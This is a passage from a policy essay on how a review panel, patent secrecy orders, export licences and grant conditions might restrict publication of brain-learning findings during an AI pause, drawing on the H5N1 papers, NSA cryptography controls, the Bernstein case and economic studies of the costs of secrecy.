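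The advisory board met again at the end of March. By then both teams had revised their papers, and Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, contrary to many press reports. Officials also gave the board a classified briefing. This time the members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. They explained that the revised papers did not seem to allow immediate misuse, and that knowledge of the mutations could help health officials watch for them in wild viruses. Michael Osterholm, one of the members, complained afterwards that the organisers had arranged the meeting to produce that result.

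The Dutch government separately told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science* in Washington. European law requires a licence to export certain technology that has both civilian and military uses, and sending the paper without one would have been a crime. Basic research is exempt, but officials thought his work was too practical to qualify. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in late April. A Dutch court agreed with the government in 2013. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

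*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with the mutations included. The dispute had delayed them until roughly five to six months after the board's first recommendation.

The review came too late to do much else. When NIH funded the two projects, it could have asked for a different experiment or a plan for publication. By December, an audience in Malta had heard the main result, and editors, referees and colleagues had copies of the papers, so the board had to choose between publishing the details and withholding information that many people already knew.

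Its first recommendation would also have revealed the most useful fact, that H5N1 could spread between mammals after a few mutations. Before 2011, a hostile laboratory could not have been sure this was possible. With the conclusion published, it would have known that the search for those mutations was worth the effort. A panel reviewing brain research would have the same problem if it let a team announce that the cortex's learning rule cut the need for training data tenfold while withholding the rule itself.

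The delay did have some benefits. It gave Fouchier time to correct a serious misunderstanding and pushed the US government to issue its first dual-use policy, on the day the board began its second meeting. Reviewers of a brain finding might likewise discover within a few weeks that the first reports had exaggerated it.

### How often review changes a paper

Outright refusals on biosecurity grounds seem to be extremely rare. In *Biosecurity and the Review and Publication of Dual-Use Research of Concern* (2012), Patrone, Resnik and Chin surveyed 127 chief editors of life science journals in 27 countries. Only 11 had experience reviewing a paper for biosecurity, and none had refused one on those grounds. The survey did not count papers that authors changed or never submitted because they expected biosecurity objections.

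By its own count, the American Society for Microbiology received almost 14,000 manuscripts for its journals in 2002, the year after the anthrax attacks. Editors gave special attention to about 300 that dealt with listed agents, or about 2% of the total. They sent two of those to the full publications board, or about one in 7,000 of all submissions.

The record for funding decisions is similar. Reason (2025) reported that the health department's panel, which began work after the 2017 policy, reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The panel never received the controversial coronavirus experiments in Wuhan that NIH was helping to fund.

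The refusal rate could be low either because dangerous papers are rare or because reviewers are failing to spot them. The Wuhan example suggests that at least some of the failures happen earlier, when somebody decides whether to send a case to the panel at all. This stage would matter even more for brain research, since neuroscientists would make most of those decisions.

### Neuroscience's own reviews

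Neuroscientists have discussed dual use for years, but they have mostly considered military and intelligence uses. The fullest discussion came from the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme that ended in 2023 and built computer models of the brain. In 2018 its ethics group published an *Opinion on "Responsible Dual Use"*. The project's European grant allowed only civilian research, but the group thought this rule too weak because armed forces can also read and apply civilian findings. The group proposed looking at political, security, intelligence and military uses together.

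The opinion mainly recommended training researchers, discussing possible misuse early and giving people somewhere to take their concerns. It did not propose a system for examining papers before publication. It discussed AI chiefly as something that armies and police might use, and did not address the possibility that a finding about the cortex might make AI cheaper to train during a pause.

*From Healthcare to Warfare and Reverse* (2018), by Ienca, Jotterand and Elger, similarly proposed regulation, codes of conduct and better awareness to stop people from misusing neurotechnology. No funder or journal appears to run a regular dual-use review of neuroscience papers. A brain panel would therefore have no past decisions to follow and no pool of experienced reviewers.

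### A trial review of one paper

A recent paper on how the cortex learns is a good test case because it is about as close to the feared finding as neuroscience has come. *Nature* published it on 25 February 2026, and an earlier version, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), gives the details. The MIT team investigated whether individual neurons in the cortex receive their own signals for how to change or all receive the same one.

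Suppose two groups of neurons both start with an activity of 0.5, and a task requires the first group to be 0.4 more active than the second. If every neuron receives a signal to raise its activity by 0.1, the gap stays at zero however often the signal repeats. If the first group receives a signal to rise by 0.1 and the second to fall by 0.1, the gap reaches 0.4 in two steps. A set of individual signals like this is called a vectorized signal. Neurons can also learn from one shared signal, such as a burst of dopamine after a reward, but this takes trial and error because the signal doesn't indicate which neurons' activity helped.

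Normally nobody knows which neurons should become more active and which less, so the MIT team decided this themselves. They chose two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex and linked their activity to a striped pattern on a screen. When the first group was more active than the second, the pattern turned towards a target angle, and reaching the target earned the mouse a reward. All six mice improved, mainly by reducing the second group's activity.

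The team recorded each neuron near its cell body and further out along its dendrites, the branches that receive signals from other cells. The two recordings usually rose together, but sometimes the dendrite's response was larger or smaller than the cell body's activity would predict. A program could use these differences to tell rewarded trials from unrewarded ones with 63% accuracy, which is better than chance.

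More importantly, the differences had opposite signs in the two groups. When the pattern was turning towards the target, dendrites in the first group responded more strongly than expected and those in the second group more weakly. When it was turning away, this reversed. When the team used light to switch on cells that inhibit the dendrites, the opposing signals disappeared and the mice no longer learned the task properly.

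A panel could work through the paper like this, using the definition suggested earlier:

| Question | Evidence | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a new result about how a brain changes with experience? | The abstract | Yes, so the panel must review it |
| Does it contain a rule that a programmer could use? | The results and methods | Only part of one |
| Do AI developers already have something as good? | Comparison with backpropagation | Yes |
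| How much was public already? | Preprints and earlier models | Almost all |
| Is there a specific reason to expect a threefold saving? | No training test in the paper | No |

The second answer depends on what the paper leaves out. Francioni and colleagues found that the signals followed whether the error was growing or shrinking, whereas the classic form of backpropagation uses the error itself. But they did not establish where the signals come from, and they could not tell whether the signals change the strength of connections or only affect the neuron's activity at that moment. A programmer would have to invent a way to produce the signals and a way to use them to change connections.

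Backpropagation alternates between a forward pass, which produces an answer, and a backward pass, which works out the corrections. An AI engineer on the panel might still worry because the cortex may be able to do both at once by keeping the corrections in the dendrites. If the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, removing it entirely would cut the total to a third, which is exactly the suggested threshold. But a network that copied the cortex would still have to calculate the corrections and apply them to every connection, which is most of what the backward pass does. It would need about as many operations, though it might spend less time waiting and perhaps less on communication between chips.

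AI researchers also knew of the idea already. The 2023 paper *Discrimination and learning of temporal input sequences in a cerebellar Purkinje cell* credited one group with proposing backpropagation through dendrites and another with making it work in a model. In 2025, *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* described an artificial network that sends error information down through the dendrites of its model neurons. The MIT experiment gave these theories biological support, which is very important for neuroscience but does not make the networks any faster.

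The authors' comments might alarm an inexperienced reviewer. In MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' account, Mark Harnett, who led the team, hoped the work would help people build better brain-inspired models, and Vincent Tang thought it would encourage machine learning researchers to propose new hypotheses for neuroscientists to test. University announcements often mention such hopes. They are a reason for a panel to read the paper carefully, but they aren't evidence of the size of the effect.

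The panel could then choose among four outcomes, of which publication in full looks clearly right. Delaying the paper at the journal would have achieved almost nothing, because the team had posted the first version online in November 2023, 27 months before *Nature* printed it. To have any effect, a brain review would need to come before the first preprint, and probably before the first conference talk.

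Leaving out details would also work badly. In the bird flu papers, the details were the dangerous part, because nobody can make the virus just from knowing that it can spread. Here an AI developer would care about the conclusion, which fits in one sentence: neurons with opposite effects on the error receive opposite signals. The methods explain how to record from a mouse's dendrites. Removing them would make the result harder for neuroscientists to check but wouldn't affect a programmer. The panel could also limit access to the recordings, but they come from six mice doing one small task, and nobody has suggested that they contain a better way to train AI.

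The panel might do more good by clearing the paper and asking the team to get in touch before posting any follow-up that explains how connections use the signals. But this request would cover only one laboratory, and another might reach the next step first. Other groups can run experiments of this type. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, a separate study from 2026, ten mice learned to control a moving reward port with a single neuron.

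### How much work a panel would have

No brain panel exists, so any estimate of its workload rests on assumptions. This one uses the earlier figure of 5,000 papers a year and assumes that authors and editors answer a short list of questions about each paper and refer the doubtful ones to the panel. It also assumes that three reviewers spend five hours each on a referred paper and that discussion and writing up take another five hours, for a total of 20. A full-time reviewer is assumed to work 1,600 hours a year.

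Screening can refer or restrict a harmless paper, which is a false alarm, or let a dangerous one through, which is a miss. Suppose that two of the 50,000 papers in a decade are dangerous, and that the panel restricts 5% of the harmless papers it sees and clears 20% of the dangerous ones. The table compares three ways of screening, assuming that a screen which refers more papers misses fewer dangerous ones. The 2% figure is close to what the microbiology journals experienced in 2002, while the other rates are guesses.

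| | Narrow screen | Middle screen | Broad screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless papers referred | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Dangerous papers not referred | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Referrals a year | 100 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Full-time reviewers needed | 1.3 | 6.3 | 19 |
| Harmless papers restricted in ten years | 50 | 250 | 750 |
| Dangerous papers restricted in ten years, out of 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Even the broad screen needs only about 19 reviewers, though qualified people outside the AI companies could be hard to find. False alarms are a more serious problem than staffing. The middle screen restricts about 250 harmless papers for every one or two dangerous ones. Moving from the narrow screen to the middle one restricts roughly 400 extra harmless papers for each extra dangerous one it stops, and moving from the middle screen to the broad one restricts about 2,100 for each.

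Whether 400 is too many depends on what the dangerous paper contains. Many people who support a pause would accept losing 400 ordinary papers to hold back a learning rule that cut computation a hundredfold. Losing that many to hold back a threefold cut seems far too much. If dangerous papers appear once in 50 years instead of twice in ten, every ratio becomes ten times worse.

An easier way to improve the figures is to make the panel more accurate. By requiring an engineering test before it restricted any paper, the panel could cut the share of harmless papers it wrongly restricts from 5% to 1%. The middle screen would then lead to 50 wrongful restrictions in a decade, as few as the narrow one. But a panel that requires strong evidence will also clear more dangerous papers. If it missed 50% of those it reviewed instead of 20%, the middle screen would stop only 0.8 of the two dangerous papers,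 no more than the narrow screen stops with a fifth of the referrals.

Reviews would also delay publication. If every review took 90 days, the target in the US biology policy, the middle screen would hold up 500 papers a year for three months each and then release about 475 of them unchanged. For papers already going through peer review, most of that time would overlap with the journal's own review. Preprints have no such waiting period, so they would be delayed for the full three months. A quick first reading that decided obvious cases, such as the dendrite paper, within a week would remove most of the delay.

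Misses are harder to measure than false alarms, since nobody complains about a dangerous paper that the panel never saw. The U.S. Government's 2026 policy allows its review body to audit up to 25% of the projects that scientists have declared harmless. Doing the same for brain papers would mean checking about 1,100 a year under the middle screen. These audits would show whether authors were answering the questions honestly, but they would rarely find a miss. With only two dangerous papers in a decade and one in five slipping past the screen, auditing a quarter of the papers that passed would find a dangerous one about once a century. The panel would learn more by disguising older papers whose usefulness to AI is already known and sending them to editors among the ordinary manuscripts. If editors failed to refer 10 out of 50, the panel's first estimate of the miss rate would be 20%.

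## Weaker legal tools and the cryptography precedent

A panel that found a dangerous paper would still need some way to hold it back. Without a new secrecy law, the US government could use patent secrecy orders, export licences or conditions on research grants, and journals could set policies of their own. Each of these has large gaps:

| Tool | Whom it reaches | When it applies | What it misses |
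|---|---|---|---|
| Patent secrecy order | Anyone who applies for a US patent | After the application arrives | Anyone who publishes without seeking a patent |
| Export licence | Anyone who shares listed technology with a foreigner, even inside the United States | Before the sharing | Published results and most university research |
| Grant condition | Laboratories that take the money | From the award onwards | Companies, privately funded laboratories and theorists without a grant |
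| Journal policy | Authors who submit to that journal | At submission | Preprints, talks and other journals |

Between the 1970s and 2000, the government tried several of these tools on cryptography. That effort is the closest precedent for controlling learning rules, because officials were often trying to contain an algorithm that any programmer could write down and run.

### Secrecy orders on patent applications

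Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a government agency can have the patent office order an inventor to keep an invention secret. According to the office's notice in the Federal Register (2025), it must issue the order whenever the head of an interested agency thinks that publication would harm national security. While the order lasts, the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent. Orders run for a year, but agencies renew most of them. In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations found six orders still in force on code machines and similar inventions from the 1930s.

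The latest available count of secrecy orders in force is 6,543, from the video *Your patent sucks*. The video is not an official source, but the number is plausible, since patent office data published by the Federation of American Scientists (2017) showed 5,784 orders at the end of fiscal 2017, about a hundred more than the year before. New orders are rare, at about 50 a year out of 600,000 applications, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). Even fewer are imposed on private inventors whose work the government has no stake in. There were 39 of these "John Doe" orders in fiscal 2017 and 18 in fiscal 2025.

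A secrecy order would seldom apply to a discovery about the brain, because neuroscientists usually publish their results without patenting them and US law does not allow patents on abstract mathematical rules. A company might apply to patent a chip or program that used a learning rule, but it could also keep the rule as a trade secret. The US Army did much the same in 1937, when it decided that two inventions by the cryptologist William Friedman were too important to describe in a patent application.

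Inventors under an order can claim compensation, which might make a similar rule for brain findings easier to accept. But few inventors have received any. The House committee counted 29 claims against the Defense Department since 1945, although the armed services' patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders.

### Export licences for knowledge

US export law covers knowledge as well as goods. The State Department licenses exports of weapons and the technical data behind them, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. The law also counts it as a "deemed export" when a foreign citizen working in the United States gains access to controlled technology (Federation of American Scientists, 2006). If Commerce put the stroke laboratory's equation on its control list, the postdoctoral researcher might need a licence to email it to Germany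 and another to present it to her own group with a foreign student in the room.

For now, an exemption covers nearly all such work. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains that Commerce's rules do not apply to technology that arises from fundamental research and is intended for publication. Research counts as fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish and share such results widely and the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

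That last condition could cause trouble for a control on brain findings, because a laboratory that agreed to let a panel hold back its papers would arguably have accepted a national security restriction. It could lose the exemption for the whole project, and its foreign staff might then need licences to hear about any part of the work that was on the control list. A law creating the panel should state that a laboratory does not lose the exemption by submitting a paper for review.

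Commerce has come close to regulating neurotechnology once. A brain-computer interface links a brain to an outside device, for example to let a paralysed person control a machine. In November 2018 the department named these interfaces among the emerging technologies it might control, and received about 13 comments on them, many of which warned against broad rules. It sought comments again in October 2021, in a Federal Register (2021) notice with 12 main questions on matters such as foreign competition, hacking and military use. The department asked how AI and brain-computer interfaces might affect each other's development, but not whether knowledge of the brain could help somebody train an AI system.

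Companies objected most strongly to deemed-export controls. "People not born in the U.S. built this industry," said Matt Angle, who runs the interface company Paradromics (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). The inquiry was still on Commerce's list of proposed rules in September 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). It had produced no controls after nearly eight years, and in July 2026, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the department's new agenda listed the rule as withdrawn.

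This suggests that export law treats neuroscience as a medical and commercial field with some military uses. It is weaker evidence about a pause, when officials would have a more urgent reason to act. Commerce can also move faster than this. In January 2025 it imposed controls on some biotechnology equipment through an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has addressed public comments. But the 2018 law on emerging technologies requires a comment period. It also requires officials to consider whether other countries are developing the same technology and whether a control would slow its spread. A control on cortical learning research would be hard to justify on either count, because laboratories in many countries study it.

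### Grants and the 1985 directive

A funder can set conditions without passing a law or listing a technology. In the United States, however, National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985, limits the conditions federal funders may set. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded research at a university, the government should classify the information. Otherwise, agencies may not restrict how researchers carry out or report the work unless a statute provides for it.

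The directive is still in force. Mayer Brown described it as current in March 2026. According to COGR, an association of research universities, the Defense Department reaffirmed it in guidance released in August 2025, which tells officials to avoid publication reviews of fundamental research unless a law or regulation explicitly requires them.

But the government keeps adding conditions on the people and institutions that researchers work with. In 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, told a group of universities to audit their foreign collaborations by 31 August or lose eligibility for future research funding. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) calls for automated security vetting of grant proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects. These measures are mainly about foreign influence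 and theft. A condition that let officials block a paper on cortical learning would go further and conflict with NSDD-189.

A president could remove the conflict by amending NSDD-189 without Congress, and a statute restricting the publication of brain findings would override the directive. NSDD-189 therefore protects neuroscientists from an overeager funding agency, but not from a president or Congress determined to enforce a pause.

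Classification, which the directive still allows, fits brain research poorly. President Carter's 1978 order on secrecy barred officials from classifying basic research that was "not clearly related to the national security". But the order did include one useful procedure, similar to the short hold suggested earlier for brain findings. If a contractor for an agency without the power to classify produced information that seemed to need classifying, the contractor had to protect it and send it to an agency with that power, which then had 30 days to decide. The office overseeing the system had handled no such cases by September 1980, so there was little chance to learn how the procedure worked.

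### How the NSA tried to control cryptography

Governments did most of the serious work on codes until the 1970s, when university mathematicians and computer scientists took up the subject. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worried that foreign governments might learn their codes were weak and replace them, or that an academic might publish a method like one the United States was using.

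In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded much of the academic work on cryptography, and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all of it. The NSF's staff had checked nearly two years earlier and been told that no such directive covered research. The staff agreed to let NSA experts comment on the technical quality of grant proposals, but not to weigh the security implications. One of the visitors later described the meeting as if the staff had agreed to security reviews too.

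The NSA used patent law next. In 1978 it obtained secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three other inventors. After the press publicised Davida's case, the agency's director, Bobby Inman, had a committee of senior staff review the order. The committee found it unjustified because the material was already in print. The committee disagreed about the scrambler, so Inman approved that order himself, on the principle that doubtful cases should be decided in favour of national security. By 1980 the agency had only seven secrecy orders left, none later than 1967, so both 1978 orders were no longer in force.

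In Davida's case, a middle manager who knew the subject still suppressed something that was already public. A panel reviewing brain research could easily make the same mistake because the literature is so large. Applying Inman's rule for doubtful cases would be worse, since nearly all the doubtful papers would be harmless.

Funding was a less visible tool. In August 1980 an NSF official phoned Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the RSA code, to say that the foundation would not pay for parts of his proposed research. The next day Inman phoned to say that the NSA wanted to fund that work. Adleman refused the agency's money, partly because he did not know what would happen if it tried to classify his results. He had lost public funding for part of his research without any change in the law or involvement by a court.

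Inman at first wanted new legislation, but he settled for talks with academics in a Public Cryptography Study Group. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the group. The House committee welcomed the talks but worried that the academics were taking the NSA's word that there was a danger, since the NSA could not tell them exactly what it was. The academics had not even received a Justice Department opinion that bore directly on their work.

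In 1981 the group recommended voluntary review. Authors would send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication and could refuse any changes it requested. Davida, a member, dissented. The arrangement depended on goodwill, and it faded as the field grew beyond the people who had agreed to it. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Xerox complied, but someone with a copy gave it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

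Voluntary review might last longer in a small field. Few laboratories are trying to emulate brains, and many of the people involved care about AI risk, so they may be more willing to cooperate than the cryptographers were. But most neuroscientists have never thought about a pause.

### Bernstein and the encryption rules

The State Department's arms export rules treated encryption devices and the technical data behind them as munitions. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that these rules were unconstitutional where they stopped private scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas without a licence. It added that compulsory review before publication might be lawful if it had proper safeguards and precise guidelines. Inman disagreed with the opinion, and the rules stayed in place.

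Daniel Bernstein challenged them in the 1990s. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, based on a hash function, which turns an input into a short scrambled output. He described it as an academic paper, as code, and as English instructions that restated the code almost line by line. When he asked whether he could publish, the State Department replied that he needed a licence for all three. It exempted the paper only in June 1995, after he had sued.

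Marilyn Patel, the trial judge, ruled in 1996 that the code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. President Clinton then moved regulation of most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which wrote new rules. Patel struck those down too in 1997, but her order did not take effect while the government appealed.

On 6 May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the district judge's decision in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* by two to one, on somewhat narrower grounds. The majority found that the rules made scientists get a licence before they published, gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked adequate safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export went against national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but could refer a case to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant could not challenge the final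 decision in court.

This case set no precedent that binds other courts, although online discussions often credit it with establishing that code is free speech. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the appeal before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The rehearing never took place. According to Brausch's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2016), the government loosened its rules on openly published encryption code, and the appeals court sent the case back to Patel in April 2000.

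Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of them, and said officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. In 2003 Patel dismissed the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. Brausch reports that Bernstein lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue, while Bernstein writes on cr.yp.to that the dispute was not yet ripe for a decision. On either account, he lost because the government no longer seemed likely to use the rules against him.

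A related case left a more lasting ruling. Peter Junger, a law professor, had also challenged the encryption rules, and the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects people who publish software. The court sent the case back to the trial court, and Junger recalls in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* that he settled to avoid risking that victory. However, no surviving appeals ruling strikes down a licensing system for code.

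The encryption rules had the same weakness as a test that restricts brain findings based on their form. The Commerce Department controlled code on a floppy disk but not the same code in print, though it reserved the right to restrict printed code that a scanner could easily read.

### Speed and legal strength

The fastest tool during a pause would be an informal request. On the day a finding came to light, an official could call the few laboratories working on emulation and ask them to withhold it. The request would raise little constitutional difficulty as long as the laboratories were truly free to refuse.

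Grant conditions would probably be the quickest binding tool. Once the president had amended NSDD-189, agencies could add a review clause to new awards within weeks, though existing grants might have to wait for renewal. A secrecy order needs a patent application, which researchers may never file. Export controls need a definition of the technology, and Commerce did not settle on one for brain-computer interfaces.

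Grant conditions also have a good chance of surviving in court, because a laboratory that dislikes the terms can turn down the money. A court could still strike them down. COGR reported in September 2025 that a federal court had cancelled the government's freeze on Harvard's research grants, partly because the freeze violated the First Amendment. A clause that applied a technical test to one funded project would be much easier to defend than one that punished a university for its views or restricted work the grant had not paid for.

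Secrecy orders are harder to judge. By 1980 no court had reviewed whether a particular order was justified, and nobody had tested the Act against the First Amendment. Requiring an export licence to publish a learning rule looks like the weakest option, since the Justice Department itself thought the cryptography version was unconstitutional. The 60-day hold suggested earlier would avoid some of the faults the Bernstein panel found, because it would have a fixed deadline and a court hearing. It would still need a more precise standard than "specific reason to expect" a threefold saving, and Congress would have to pass it. Until then, the government could bind a university laboratory through its grant, but would have no comparable power over a privately funded company like Flourish.

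## What secrecy would cost emulation research

A government could use these tools to withhold a single learning rule or to restrict access to most of the data and software that emulation researchers rely on. The second would do far more damage because the field depends heavily on sharing.

### How the fly map was made and used

In 2018 a team led by Davi Bock released electron microscope images of a female fruit fly's entire brain. Turning such images into a connectome requires tracing every neuron through thousands of thin slices. A group at Princeton had software that did most of the tracing but sometimes cut a neuron in two or joined two together. So in 2019 the group opened the correction work to any fruit fly researcher through an online project called FlyWire.

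*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports that hundreds of scientists and proofreaders from more than 50 laboratories then joined the project. Paid teams at Princeton and Cambridge did much of the later work, with help from a company in Davao City in the Philippines. Volunteers came from Eyewire, an online game in which players trace neurons. One contributor listed a senior high school in Taiwan as their affiliation.

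They made 3,013,513 corrections at an average of 79 seconds each, which is about 66,000 hours, or 33 years of full-time work for one person. The finished map has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. An earlier project spent 50 person-years correcting a map of only part of the brain, but it used different images and software, so openness explains at most part of the difference.

FlyWire also used results from other groups. One had already located the synapses, and another had predicted which chemical messenger each neuron releases. FlyWire members labelled more than 114,000 neurons, often drawing on years of work on one part of the brain. Three of them noticed that a lopsided structure seemed to be on the wrong side, which few people outside their speciality would have spotted. The original imaging turned out to have swapped left and right.

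Anyone can download the map, and other groups soon built on it. Shiu and colleagues used it to build the feeding and grooming model mentioned earlier (*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, 2024). Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold, and the map determines how strongly one neuron affects another. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) describes a fly connectome built into the controller of a simulated body.

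Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) credits five people with joining Shiu's model to a published model of fly vision and a published simulated body. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. The company says the fly integrates earlier work and largely lacks learning and plasticity.

Another group added some learning in October 2026. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) used a newer map that covers a female fly's nerve cord as well as her brain. It kept every setting from Shiu's model and used the same simulated body as Eon. Without any training, the simulated fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources placed behind obstacles. When the group scrambled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, the fly reached 18%.

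They then added a learning rule that neuroscientists had already published. When a fly smells something and dopamine arrives, certain connections in the mushroom body, a centre for odour learning, grow weaker. With this rule, the simulated fly learned to turn away from an odour it had previously approached. However, the group had to reduce one class of connections by hand to 15% of the strength read from the map before the learning was specific to that odour.

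If the dopamine rule had been kept secret, Minnick and colleagues could still have built a simulated fly that finds odours, but probably not one that learns to avoid them. Without the map, the model settings and the simulated body, they could hardly have started.

### What the field still lacks

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including people in overlapping fields. Schons describes the work as siloed across academic laboratories, and no single group has the people or equipment to do all of it.

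Emulation research is mainly short of data. Most connectomes don't show which proteins a synapse contains, although these affect its strength. Most models leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits behave. Researchers also very rarely have a map and recordings of activity from the same animal. Groups at Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus have spent more than $10 million since 2019 on one such pair for a young zebrafish. They recorded 70,000 neurons and then imaged the same fish's brain. In March 2025 they published a benchmark based on the recordings, which lets other groups test how well their models predict the fish's brain activity.

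Researchers can fill some gaps by pooling their data. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a project that combined recordings of 284 worms from several sources and used them to train networks that could predict a worm's neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The project would have had far less data if each laboratory had kept its recordings private.

The field also has no agreed way to judge whether an emulation is faithful. Developing one will probably require several groups to run the same tests on each other's models. The digital sphinx, which puts a worm connectome in a fly's body, offers one way to check whether a fly model's lifelike behavior depends at all on the fly's brain.

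### Does openness make emulation safer?

Part of the case for openness is that it may make emulation safer. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argued in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that this depends on computer security. If owners can secure the computers that run emulations, open development seems to make emulation safer, but if computers are bound to be insecure and processing time is easy to steal, openness may make it more dangerous. They saw some reason to think that computers could be secured, and tentatively recommended open science and open-source software.

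They also thought emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because computers would be slower then and its effects more gradual. This also favours sharing, which speeds up the work. The argument is weaker under a pause that limits chip production, because computers would improve more slowly and waiting would matter less.

This reasoning applies much better to emulation software than to learning rules. Someone who downloads the software still needs a scanned brain and thousands of chips, and the owners can guard both. But an AI developer who reads a learning rule can run it on chips they already have, however well the emulation laboratory protects its own computers.

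The risk of publishing a learning rule depends partly on whether governments can control AI chips. If inspectors can account for nearly all of them, a developer who reads about a new rule has nowhere to use it on a dangerous scale. If many chips are hidden, the developer may be able to. The risk also depends on how much the rule improves efficiency. Publishing a modest improvement is fairly safe, but publishing a very large one is dangerous. A hundredfold cut in computation, for example, would make even home computers a concern.

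Eckersley and Sandberg suggested, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Publishing maps and scanning methods helps with scanning, whereas publishing a learning rule adds to the understanding, so even people who accept their argument have less reason to want open learning rules than open maps. The two are hard to separate completely, though, because someone might work out an unpublished learning rule from public recordings.

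### What happened when governments or companies closed off knowledge

Nobody has measured the effect of secrecy on emulation research, but economists have studied it in other fields. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines about 11,200 secrecy orders that the US patent office issued during the Second World War, covering roughly one patent application in 25. The office lifted most of the remaining orders at once on 30 November 1945, so an invention filed in 1940 could have stayed secret for five years, but one filed in mid-1945 for only a few months.

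Gross used this difference to estimate the effect of longer secrecy, comparing secret patents with others of the same type and year. Among inventors who had no wartime research contract with the government, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The difference was clearest in citations from patents filed three or four years later, and then it faded. Secrecy seems to have reduced follow-up invention for a few years, but the ideas were not lost for good.

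Companies with a high share of secret patents in a technology were also more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and those without government contracts reacted most. Gross can't be sure whether they stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents, but he thinks the pattern among small companies points to less research.

Gross found no detectable loss of citations for government contractors, who could ask permission to disclose a secret invention to people who needed it, especially military suppliers. This suggests that an approved emulation project might do reasonably well under secrecy while everyone outside it fell behind. The secrecy orders also limited the spread of information, since new technical terms from secret patents became much more common in books only after 1945.

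These results come from companies in wartime, so they are a rough guide to university science. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger studied scientists directly in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018). The First World War cut off scientists on each side from the other side's research, and a boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies continued after the war. The economists compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. After 1914, the first group published fewer papers in top journals and produced less work that earned Nobel nominations.

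The loss was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. A control on learning rules could therefore do a lot of harm to research even though it would cover few papers. An account of how the cortex learns would be among the most important results in neuroscience, and many other scientists would want to build on it.

In *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), Fiona Murray and colleagues studied the effect of greater openness on research. DuPont held patent rights over two kinds of engineered mice, one prone to cancer and one in which scientists could switch off a gene in chosen tissues. In 1998 and 1999, NIH reached agreements that made it easier for academics to use and share these mice. Research based on them then increased relative to research on other engineered mice. Much of the increase came from new researchers and new lines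 of enquiry, which would matter to emulation research because so few people work in it.

Heidi Williams measured a similar effect in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). The company Celera sequenced some human genes before the public Human Genome Project did, and restricted use of its data for up to two years. Those genes later had about 20% to 30% less research and product development than genes that had always been public. Of these cases, this one is most like a closed connectome, because the restriction covered data that many laboratories wanted. Dorkenwald and colleagues cite the Human Genome Project, which released its sequences daily, as a model for sharing brain maps before they are finished.

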